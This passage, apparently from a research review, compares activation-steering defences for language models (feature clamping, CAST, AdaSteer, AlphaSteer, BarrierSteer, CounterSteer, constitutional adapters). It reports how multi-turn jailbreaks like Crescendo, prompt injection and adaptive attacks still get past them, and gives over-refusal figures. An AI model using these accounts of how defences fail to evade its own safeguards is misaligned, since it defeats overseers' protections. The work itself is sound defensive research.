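Amplifying a refusal feature is expected to cause more refusals, but it is harder to explain why it also causes wrong answers to arithmetic problems. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered Phi-3 Mini's answers on any of the accuracy tests, so its errors came from questions it tried to answer. One problem was to find how many units were empty in a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, three quarters of them occupied. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270, more than twice the number of units in the building.

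Clamping feature 22373 to 12 lowered accuracy in all 57 MMLU subjects, even those without alarming content, such as mathematics. The smallest drop was in college mathematics, from 35% to 30%, but the model had already been close to guessing there. The largest was in high school world history, from 81% to 27%. Accuracy held up comparatively well in anatomy, at 50%, and on a set of miscellaneous general-knowledge questions, at 57%.

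Question length might explain part of this pattern. MMLU's high school history questions usually include a passage, and its professional medicine questions, on which accuracy fell from 74% to 26%, often include a long description of a patient's case. Steering may make it harder for the model to use a long text. If so, it would also do more damage late in a conversation. But accuracy also fell to about the level of guessing on econometrics and college chemistry, where the questions are much shorter, so length can explain only part of the loss.

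O'Brien and colleagues noticed that the steered model chose answer C on MMLU far more often than any other. The correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters, so a model that always chose C would score about 25%, and this bias helps explain why the steered model scored near that level. But accuracy fell even further on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice, so the preference for C seems to be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

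The SAE's imperfect reconstruction isn't to blame either, since it does little harm on its own and the steered runs added the error back.

#### Steering with a philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether greater caution itself makes a model less capable, by amplifying an unrelated feature, number 216, for Western philosophy. Accuracy on the general tests fell by as much as it had with the refusal feature, and in some cases by more. Asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model discussed Kant's idea of the self. It also credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing", though it still gave the correct location of the United Nations headquarters.

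A single control feature is limited evidence, and this one isn't completely separate from refusal. It came from the same list of features active during a refusal, and clamping it made the model refuse more safe prompts, though some of those refusals may be philosophical digressions that the judging model misclassified. Still, the result is hard to explain if caution alone causes the loss of accuracy.

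Steering has also lowered performance in other models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B with three features unrelated to safety, one at a time. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 33.3% with the third.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description of a behaviour and selects SAE features and steering strengths to produce it. They tried 14 behaviours, including humour and empathy, on 171 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 86% to 73% in Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy did not fall when they asked for the same behaviours in the prompt instead.

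Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering itself causes most of the damage, rather than the behaviour it produces. Their comparison supports this, but the behaviour may still contribute, because Auto Steer changed it more than prompting did. The smaller model's accuracy also varied with the target behaviour, from 25% when steered to be educational to 61% when steered to be concise. Some of the loss comes from broken formatting, since they counted answers without the required tag as wrong.

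#### Unusual activations or entangled features

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes two ways steering could cause this kind of damage. It may push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, so those layers process them badly. Or the steering direction may overlap with other features, so amplifying one concept also changes others.

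*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) offers some support for the first explanation. Anthropic researchers usually had to clamp a feature beyond its observed range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, so one feature has to be unusually strong to match their combined effect. At extreme values, such as 100 times the feature's observed maximum, the model often repeated one token indefinitely. The same reasoning would also help explain why CC-Delta, which spreads its edit over many features, kept MMLU scores nearly intact on most models.

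Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29, MMLU accuracy changed little at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Since the features represent different concepts but share this range, steering strength seems to affect accuracy more than the choice of feature does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses steering strengths as multiples of each feature's maximum observed activation. If these factors use the same units, a feature could be set well above its normal range before accuracy suffered.

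*Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a similar idea in its mathematical account of steering. It gives each activation a validity score between 0 and 1 and assumes that stronger steering lowers both this score and, as a result, the model's abilities. Because the paper assumes this decline, its account describes the pattern but doesn't independently confirm the cause.

Phi-3 Mini's results depend on the direction in which clamping moves the activation as well as the distance. Clamping any inactive feature to 12 moves the activation by 12 units. With feature 22373, this cut MMLU to 36.0% and GSM8K to 35.6%, but with feature 20528, another refusal feature, it cut them only to 57.5% and 76.9%. A value of 12 might be close to normal for one feature and extreme for the other, which would fit the first explanation. Or feature 22373 might overlap more with directions the model uses for other tasks, which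 would fit the second.

Anthropic's results also support entanglement. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a measure of age bias by 13%, although the feature did not necessarily fire in text about age. MMLU scores held up in this range, so concepts can interfere with one another before steering does general damage. Both explanations may therefore be right, with entanglement causing side effects at moderate strengths and unusual activations causing the collapse at high ones. Pushing activations the same distance in random directions would help to tell the two explanations apart. O'Brien and colleagues call their observations phenomenological, meaning they describe the damage without explaining its mechanism.

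#### How much the method matters

The number of steered tokens may be part of the explanation. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared steering methods that help a model choose between conflicting sources of information. With steering at every token, the competing methods collapsed on MMLU at their strongest settings and produced fragments of web addresses. Steering only at the last token of the prompt avoided this. The paper's own method kept most of its accuracy even with steering at every token, so the choice of features also mattered. For a refusal defence, steering a single token might be too little, because a Crescendo attacker has many turns in which to get the only harmful answer they need.

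Steering without a detector can increase refusals with little loss of performance. *CorrSteer* (2025), which selects SAE features whose activity during generation correlates with good outcomes, reports a 27.1% gain in refusals on HarmBench and a 0.21% loss on MMLU. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed low. However, the model had no safety training, so it had more room to improve than Phi-3 Mini did. MMLU scores also do not always reveal damage to longer answers, as the Llama results show. Raising the steering strength by half doubled over-refusal without increasing refusals on HarmBench.

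## Steering only when a request looks dangerous

Because most requests to a chatbot are harmless, much of the performance loss from always-on steering occurs where steering isn't needed. Conditional steering switches on only when a test flags a request as dangerous, so an operator can use a strong setting without reducing performance in every conversation. The test can be a separate classifier or a measurement of the model's own activations, and some methods also use that measurement to set the steering strength.

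### An outside classifier

O'Brien and colleagues tried the simplest version on Phi-3 Mini. A classifier labels each prompt $p$ as unsafe, $g(p) = 1$, or safe, $g(p) = 0$, and the clamping edit becomes

$$x' = x + g(p)\,(c - z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $c$ is the clamp value, $z_i$ the feature's current value and $d_i$ its direction. The classifier was a Mistral 7B model that WildGuard's creators had fine-tuned to recognise unsafe prompts, harmful answers and refusals. When it labelled a prompt safe, Phi-3 Mini ran without the SAE. When it labelled a prompt unsafe, the researchers clamped feature 22373 to 12, the setting that did so much damage when it was always on.

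| Measure | No steering | Always on | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Always-on steering raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 37.7 points. Steering only when a classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe raised them by 27.6 points and avoided nearly all of the performance loss. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the 10-point difference to unsafe prompts that the classifier labelled safe. If the prompts it flagged were typical of their kind, these figures imply that it missed about 27% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones.

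The classifier comes from the same project as the WildGuard test, so it may do worse on unfamiliar prompts. It also scored the refusals on that test, but GPT-4o scored them on XSTest, where refusals of safe prompts also barely rose.

Refusing every prompt that a classifier flags would stop at least as many unsafe requests as steering the model on those prompts. Steering is better only for safe prompts flagged by mistake, because a steered model can still answer them. This advantage is small at a clamp of 12, where Phi-3 Mini answered only about a third of the safe WildGuard prompts, but it would be larger with weaker steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering when the classifier is uncertain, which would make better use of this advantage, but they did not test it.

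They tested the classifier version only on single prompts, so its effect on Crescendo is unknown. They also expect this version to share the classifier's weakness to jailbreaks.

### CAST: a condition in the activations

A gate doesn't need a second model if the steered model's activations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ promotes refusal, and the condition vector $c$ represents the kind of request to refuse. The edit is

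$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(x,\ \mathrm{proj}_c\,x) > \tau \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c\,x$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $x = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, that part is $(3, 0)$ and the cosine is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would switch steering on. Doubling $x$ would not change the result, because the cosine depends only on direction. In practice CAST also passes the projection through a smooth function (tanh) to make the scores more predictable.

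To find a condition vector for harm, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and took the direction along which the two sets varied most. They then ran a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether steering should switch on above or below it. An operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse requests about hate speech or adult content. An operator can also reverse a condition, for example to refuse everything except legal questions.

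Lee and colleagues tested CAST on nine open models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it made the models refuse harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. Their prompts were individual requests, not multi-turn attacks.

Other groups have had more mixed results. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that the condition often failed to switch steering on, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Raising the steering strength could not make up for this, because steering was off most of the time. Gemma 2 2B kept its general ability, but CAST worsened Qwen 2.5 1.5B's MMLU score and its prediction of ordinary text.

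The timing of the check also matters. Lee and colleagues describe checking both the input and the text generated so far for a condition that, once met, keeps steering on for the rest of the answer. But *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which ran CAST with the official code, describes checking only while the model processes the prompt. In that version, an answer that turns harmful halfway through cannot trigger steering.

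### AdaSteer: a strength for each input

CAST steers every request it catches with the same strength. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2025) instead calculates a strength for each input. It starts with three groups of prompts: harmful ones the model refuses, harmful ones it answers, and harmless ones it answers. The refusal direction $d_R$ is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. The harmfulness direction $d_H$ is the average of the third group minus that of the second, so despite its name it points towards harmless requests.

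If $\mu$ is the average for harmful prompts that the model answers, an input's positions along the two directions are

$$p_R = (x - \mu)\cdot d_R, \qquad p_H = (x - \mu)\cdot d_H.$$

Each position sets one strength through a fitted line:

$$\lambda_R = w_R\,p_R + b_R, \qquad \lambda_H = w_H\,p_H + b_H.$$

To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues steered harmful prompts at different strengths and recorded how much each needed before the model refused. Prompts that lay further against the refusal direction needed more. They fitted the second line to harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, recording how much of a push towards compliance each one needed. The final edit is

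$$x' = x + \lambda_R\,d_R + \lambda_H\,(d_R\cdot d_H)\,d_R.$$

Both terms lie along $d_R$, so AdaSteer in effect uses two measurements to choose one strength. The second term is meant to cancel the first on harmless requests. Suppose the first term has a strength of 3, and the second contributes −3 on a cooking question but only −0.5 on a jailbreak. AdaSteer then applies no steering to the cooking question and steers the jailbreak with a strength of 2.5.

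Zhao and colleagues tested three models against seven attacks, none of them multi-turn. One is a role-play prompt, two optimise prompts automatically, and four disguise the request, for example in code, a cipher or a less common language. The table shows the average share of attacks that failed, the share of safe prompts answered on two over-refusal tests, and the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers to the original's on ordinary instructions. A win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

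| Model and defence | Attacks that failed | Safe prompts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 44.6% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 63.4% | 95.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer | 91.9% | 97.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 41.4% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST | 42.0% | 95.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdaSteer | 91.7% | 91.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 30.3% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
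| Gemma 2 9B, CAST | 34.1% | 82.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdaSteer | 85.9% | 92.8% | 48.3% |

The 44.6% for undefended Llama is the average of the seven published rates. The paper prints 38.1%, which does not match them.

AdaSteer roughly doubled or tripled the share of failed attacks, and only Qwen answered fewer safe prompts. CAST hardly helped Qwen or Gemma. It stopped none of the cipher attacks on any of the three models, while AdaSteer stopped 75% to 88% of them. A condition vector learned from plainly worded requests might well miss a request in cipher. But the comparison may favor AdaSteer, because Zhao and colleagues tuned it on a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test prompts.

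### AlphaSteer: an edit that vanishes on benign activations

AdaSteer still has to measure harmfulness correctly in order to cancel its own edit. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to build the exception into the edit itself. They replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that calculates the edit from the activation:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\Delta x.$$

The matrix should make $\Delta x$ zero for activations from benign prompts and equal to the refusal direction $r$ for activations from malicious prompts.

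To meet the first condition, they collect benign activations as the columns of a matrix $B$ and find the directions that none of those activations use, which mathematicians call the null space of $B$. They then build a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of an activation lying in the null space, so that $PB = 0$. Setting $\Delta = WP$ guarantees that $\Delta B = 0$ whatever $W$ is. This leaves $W$ free to meet the second condition, and they choose it by minimizing

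$$\lVert WPM - R \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert WP \rVert^2,$$

where $M$ holds the malicious activations, every column of $R$ is a copy of $r$, and $\beta$ limits the size of the edit. The solution has a closed formula, so nobody has to retrain the language model.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the second is always 0 on benign prompts. $P$ then keeps only the second number. If a typical malicious activation is (3, 2), training makes $W$ turn a 2 in that position into $r$. AlphaSteer then adds half of $r$ to a new activation of (5, 1) and a twentieth of $r$ to (5, 0.1). The steering scales with the second number, so there is no threshold to choose.

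The guarantee is weaker in practice. With more benign prompts than dimensions, their activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, which leaves no exact null space. The method then has to treat directions with very little benign activity as if they had none. The guarantee also covers only the benign activations in $B$, which come from the last token of each prompt. A harmless request whose activation is unlike any of these may still be pushed towards refusal.

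Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse a range of jailbreaks more reliably than earlier steering methods did, while largely preserving their general ability. Activations for benign requests also changed little as the steering strength increased.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to models that take images as well as text in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*. Their version, NullSteer, adds a third term to the minimization, based on how masking the most influential parts of an adversarial image changes the activations. They say this term discourages harmful directions, but the printed formula pulls the edit towards those directions, so it may contain a sign error.

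Zhu and colleagues attacked three models with images whose pixels they had altered to provoke harmful answers. On MiniGPT-4, with no limit on the size of the alterations, the attack success rate was 7.3% with NullSteer, 9.1% with ASTRA (an earlier steering defence) and 37.3% with a defence that converts unsafe images into text. On Qwen2-VL the gap was smaller, with rates of 4.6% for NullSteer and 5.0% for ASTRA. They report that models with NullSteer performed comparably to the original models on general benchmarks. An altered image is a very different threat from a persuasive conversation, so these results are weak evidence of how well NullSteer would resist multi-turn attacks.

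### BarrierSteer: a boundary around safe activations

The methods so far all push activations towards refusal. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead pushes them back towards a region that a trained classifier labels safe. The method borrows from control theory, where engineers use similar boundaries to keep robots out of dangerous states.

A small neural network gives each activation a score $b(x)$, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks the score at every token and leaves the activation alone if it is safe. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change that moves the score back towards safety fast enough. With one boundary, the solution is

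$$x'_t = x_t + \frac{\max\big(0,\; -\alpha\,b(x_t) - \nabla b\cdot(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)}{\lVert \nabla b \rVert^2}\,\nabla b,$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the activation at the previous token and $\nabla b$ is the direction in which the score at $x_t$ rises fastest.

Suppose $\nabla b$ has length one, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the score is now −2. If the last step lowered the score by 3, the correction is 3.2, which cancels the fall and adds 0.2. If the last step raised the score by 1, the activation is already recovering fast enough, so the correction is zero. When there are several boundaries, such as one per category of harm, BarrierSteer merges them into a single smooth score.

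Tran and colleagues trained the boundaries on answers to 320 HarmBench behaviours under nine attack methods, and tested them on 80 other behaviours under the same nine methods. A tenth attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, appeared only in the test. Each table entry gives the result without BarrierSteer, then with it.

| Model | Success of nine attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
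|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The nine familiar attacks almost stopped working, with little drop in MMLU scores or increase in over-refusal. The adaptive attack, which better shows what a determined attacker could do, still succeeded about half the time against Gemma.

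Steering strength also affects these results more than the paper suggests. According to the text, all four models used $\alpha = 0.01$, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match those listed elsewhere in the paper for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time against Ministral and 73% against Gemma. Only the Qwen figures use 0.01, and at 0.1 Qwen refused 60% of safe XSTest prompts. An operator would therefore have to tune the strength for each model.

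Qwen's GSM8K score fell by almost half. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.001 did not restore it, and three other steering methods caused the same drop, so the learned boundary may not be the cause.

Tran and colleagues also tested the gate separately from their edit. On Gemma, they used the same boundary to decide when to steer, but added a fixed vector, as CAST does. The nine attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% with no defence and 0% with the full method, so good detection helped little when the edit was weak.

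The corrections add little computing time. Each takes about 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen, and generating a full set of answers took 39 seconds instead of 35. Tran and colleagues leave multi-turn tests to future work. They also stress that the mathematical guarantee applies to the learned boundary, so its value depends on how well that boundary matches what is harmful in the text.

### CounterSteer: steering only some of the tokens

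A defence can also spare harmless material by steering only the tokens where an attack could be. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, applies this to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Russinovich, one of Crescendo's creators, compared pairs of cases in which a model did or did not follow such instructions and derived a direction $d$ for treating text as an instruction. CounterSteer subtracts this direction at every token that came from a tool:

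$$x' = \lVert x \rVert\,\frac{x - \alpha\sigma d}{\lVert x - \alpha\sigma d \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much activations normally vary along $d$. The fraction has length one, so multiplying by $\lVert x \rVert$ restores the activation's original length and the edit changes only its direction. The user's messages and the model's own words receive no direct edit.

Across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, CounterSteer lowered attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17% on held-out tests. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on harmless tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. On two of the models, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time, down from 67% and 73%.

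CounterSteer has no detector for an attacker to fool, but its fixed strength still leaves gaps, and a search over different wordings got past it in 3 of 18 cases. It doesn't need a detector because the software that runs the agent already tracks which tokens came from a tool, and a web page rarely contains instructions the agent should follow. Jailbreak messages can't be separated by source in this way, because they arrive in the same place as an honest user's messages, where the model has to follow instructions to be useful.

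### Gates in long conversations

None of the results above comes from a multi-turn jailbreak. Crescendo's mild messages give a gate a weaker signal of harm, and long conversations create other problems for it too.

One is the number of checks. Suppose a gate wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18,$$

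or about 18% of harmless conversations. At the 5% suggested by the WildGuard results it would be about 40%, although many of those safe prompts imitate jailbreaks and ordinary messages should cause fewer errors. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent either. A nurse asking about overdoses might set off the gate at nearly every turn, while someone planning a holiday never does. The false alarms would then affect fewer conversations but spoil those few more thoroughly.

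Repeated checks also give the defence more chances to catch an attack. A gate that catches 30% of an attacker's messages has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten, again assuming independence. But Crescendo's attacker responds to a refusal by rewording the message and trying again, so a single catch does little to stop the attack if steering then switches off. The operator could keep steering on for the rest of the conversation, even if the user edits or deletes the flagged message. With a 2% false alarm rate, this would raise the share of steered turns in harmless ten-turn conversations from 2% to about 10%.

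Gates that use activations may also steer too weakly if the conversation makes a harmful request look harmless. AdaSteer should in principle respond well to an attack such as STAR, which steadily lowers the activation's position along the refusal direction, because it steers harder as that position falls. But if the request also comes to look harmless, AdaSteer's second term grows and cancels the extra steering. AlphaSteer's edit shrinks as an activation comes to resemble benign ones. BarrierSteer checks every token of the answer, but it was trained on single exchanges. So were Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes, which labelled most of a Crescendo answer benign.

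A gate's classifier can read the whole dialogue instead of one message at a time, and a series of mild questions may reveal a purpose that no single question does. It can also read the model's draft answer before the user sees it. The WildGuard classifier can already label answers as harmful, but O'Brien and colleagues used only its labels for prompts. In a version that used both, the model would write a draft without steering, and if the classifier flagged it, the system would generate a new answer with steering on. Users would wait longer for every answer, because it could not appear word by word as the model wrote it, and a flagged answer would take about twice the computation.

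Checking drafts should work especially well against Crescendo, because its messages are mild but the final answer is harmful. Researchers already use a language model to score these answers, so a classifier could probably recognise many of them. However, the scoring model is given the attacker's goal, which a deployed classifier would have to infer. The classifier would also need the earlier conversation alongside the draft, because an attacker can collect harmful instructions in pieces that are each harmless on their own.

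## Steering designed for whole conversations

Three recent defences have been tested against multi-turn attacks. Constitutional adapters change the model's computation at every token of a conversation. A master's thesis at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) presents a method that uses feedback to adjust SAE steering while the model writes. The neural barrier function blocks messages based on a running summary of the dialogue, without changing the model.

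### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first tried the usual approach of training on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the results generalised poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks. They then trained on text that contains no harmful requests or jailbreaks and shows an AI acting on the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have.

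Another Claude model, Opus 5, wrote this text. It extracted principles from the constitution, invented situations that tested each principle, and drafted, rewrote and scored a document for each situation. After filtering, Lowet and Kurzeja had about 2,000 advice conversations and 16,300 short stories, or 45 million tokens. In a typical advice conversation, the user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm. The stories follow an AI character who behaves as the constitution describes.

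Training on such text also teaches a model things unrelated to values, such as the tone and layout of Claude's writing. To separate these from the values, Lowet and Kurzeja made a control corpus of the same size with nearly the same pipeline. They replaced the constitution with an invented handbook on careful work that has no ethical content, and the documents cover subjects such as gardening, travel and home repair. Whatever a model learns from both corpora is probably style, so subtracting the control should leave mostly the values.

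#### Editing activations or weights

Lowet and Kurzeja kept the model frozen and trained two kinds of small add-on, which they call objects. Training adjusts each object so that the model better predicts the next token in the documents.

The ReLU steer edits activations. At every layer and every token, it computes

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ is again the steering strength, and the directions $w$ and $v$ and the number $b$ are learned separately for each layer. The direction $w$ determines how much to add, and $v$ determines what to add. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$. An activation of (0.5, 2) gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so nothing changes. An activation of (3, 2) gives 2, so the object adds $2v$.

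Unlike the harm detectors in conditional steering, this gate is not trained to open for harmful requests or stay closed for harmless ones, because its training text has no harmful requests. Training even penalizes a gate that stays almost entirely closed throughout a document.

The second kind of object, a low-rank adapter (LoRA), edits weights. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \alpha BA,$$

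where $B$ has only four columns and $A$ only four rows, so a few numbers describe a change to a large matrix. Because it changes weights, a LoRA is not steering in the strict sense, but an operator can scale it or remove it just as easily.

Each kind of object comes in two versions, one trained on the constitution corpus ($C$) and one on the control corpus ($K$). For LoRAs, the difference is

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K,$$

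and the operator adds $\alpha\,\Delta W$ to the weights. The numbers inside two ReLU steers can't be subtracted in this way, because a gate may be open in one and closed in the other. Lowet and Kurzeja instead subtract what the two steers would add to the same activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,[f_C(x) - f_K(x)].$$

If the constitution steer would add (2, 3) and the control steer would add (2, 1), the model receives their difference, (0, 2), so the part they share cancels out.

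A constitutional adapter is one of these difference objects. For Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4.7 billion parameters, the ReLU version has about 330,000 parameters and the LoRA version has 426,000. Lowet and Kurzeja trained both versions on the base model, which had not yet had chat training, then attached them to the chat model without further adjustment. LoRAs trained directly on the chat model seemed to resist multi-turn attacks even better, but on Qwen they often refused ordinary coding tasks.

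#### Results against Crescendo and ActorAttack

The attacker was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed. Crescendo had ten turns and up to ten backtracks per goal, and ActorAttack typically sent 21 to 27 messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers using the StrongREJECT rubric, which gives credit only for specific and convincing help.

Without a defence, Crescendo succeeded on 99.2% of goals and ActorAttack on 95.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each defence reduced these rates by. For the trained objects, each figure is an average over three training runs.

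| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt about safety | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| System prompt summarising the constitution | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Refusal direction (difference-in-means) | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Constitution ReLU steer | 12.9 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Constitution LoRA | 10.6 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Difference ReLU steer | 15.3 | 44.0 | 29.7 |
| Difference LoRA | 23.9 | 36.2 | 30.1 |

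The constitution objects improved defence by about 15 points. The difference objects improved it by about 30, more than three times as much as the refusal direction did. But Crescendo attacks still succeeded about 84% of the time with the difference ReLU steer and 75% with the difference LoRA, and ActorAttack succeeded on 51% and 59% of goals, respectively.

Steering with the refusal direction worked far better against attacks in which each message was a fresh attempt. It cut the success rate of PAIR, the multi-query attack, from 44% to about 4%, but Crescendo's only from 99% to 91%. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar gap with attention steering, which stopped many single-message attacks but few Crescendo attacks.

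System prompts had weak results here, unlike in O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment, where a prompt worked about as well as clamping. That prompt nearly described a Crescendo attack, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja's safety prompt covers harmful requests in general and does not mention gradual escalation. Lowet and Kurzeja tried 20 versions of each prompt and found no large differences, but a prompt written for multi-turn attacks would be a fairer comparison.

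#### What the subtraction does

Used alone, the control objects weakened the model's defence against most single-message attacks, and PAIR succeeded almost every time. The difference objects might therefore work only by subtracting a tendency to comply. To test this, Lowet and Kurzeja compared the directions in the control ReLU steer with the refusal direction and found them almost exactly at right angles. They also ran the control objects in reverse, with $\alpha = -1$. This should have strengthened the defence if the objects encoded compliance, but it also weakened the defence. Lowet and Kurzeja conclude that the subtraction removes shared style, which pushes the model away from its normal behaviour whether it is added or subtracted.

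The constitution steer's directions were also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so an attack that suppresses the refusal direction, as STAR does, would not directly cancel what the constitution steer adds. Later layers could still turn that addition into a refusal, so the two methods may still share a mechanism there.

Another possibility is that the objects damage the model, and the judge rejects its harmful answers because they are poor. The control ReLU steer cut accuracy by 33 points on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. But it lowered Crescendo's success rate by less than half a point and ActorAttack's by 7 points. General damage might therefore explain a small gain against ActorAttack, such as the refusal direction's, but not a gain of 44 points.

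#### The padding test

System prompts did well against single-message jailbreaks, so Lowet and Kurzeja asked whether they fail in long conversations because the prompt ends up far from the attack. They placed up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and a fixed jailbreak template. This harmless filler adds distance without escalation.

System prompts protected the model less as the filler grew, and eventually the model did worse with a prompt than without one. The refusal direction, the constitution objects and the difference objects remained effective at every length. A system prompt sits at the start of the context, so the model has to retrieve it through attention, and earlier work found that this attention weakens over long dialogues. Steering is applied at the current token, regardless of the context's length.

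The filler also affected the undefended model, which resisted 45% of the attacks with no filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens and 36% with 65,536. Lowet and Kurzeja used only two jailbreak templates, because the undefended model's resistance to the others varied even more with filler length. They did not try repeating the system prompt just before the attack, which would be an easy way to bring the two closer together.

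Distance can explain only part of the multi-turn results. The refusal direction remained effective against padding but lowered Crescendo's success rate by only 8 points. A defence can therefore work in a long context and still fail when the conversation leads towards the harmful answer.

#### Costs and steering strength

Lowet and Kurzeja report that the difference objects and the refusal direction each raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points, averaged over two tests. The table shows results for one of these tests, XSTest, and for four tests of ability. BigCodeBench tests practical programming. The trained objects' figures are again averages over three runs.

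| Measure | No defence | Refusal direction | Difference ReLU steer | Difference LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 5.0% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.1% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 43.9% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| Function calling | 78.3% | 77.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% |

Knowledge and mathematics scores fell much less than they did when O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373. Coding and tool-use scores fell more. The difference LoRA, the best defence against Crescendo, cut the model's BigCodeBench score by nearly half. The refusal direction was a weaker defence but barely affected scores on any of the four ability tests.

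The second over-refusal test, OR-Bench-Hard, contains harmless prompts that strong models often refuse. Undefended Qwen refused about 76% of them, and the difference objects raised that rate by 6 to 8 percentage points on average.

The three training runs differed only in their random seed, but their results varied widely:

| Difference object | Points off Crescendo | Points off ActorAttack | Points added to XSTest refusals |
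|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU steer, run 1 | 3.5 | 28.2 | 11.3 |
| ReLU steer, run 2 | 14.3 | 50.6 | 19.7 |
| ReLU steer, run 3 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 31.5 |
| LoRA, run 1 | 15.8 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| LoRA, run 2 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| LoRA, run 3 | 34.3 | 47.8 | 34.6 |

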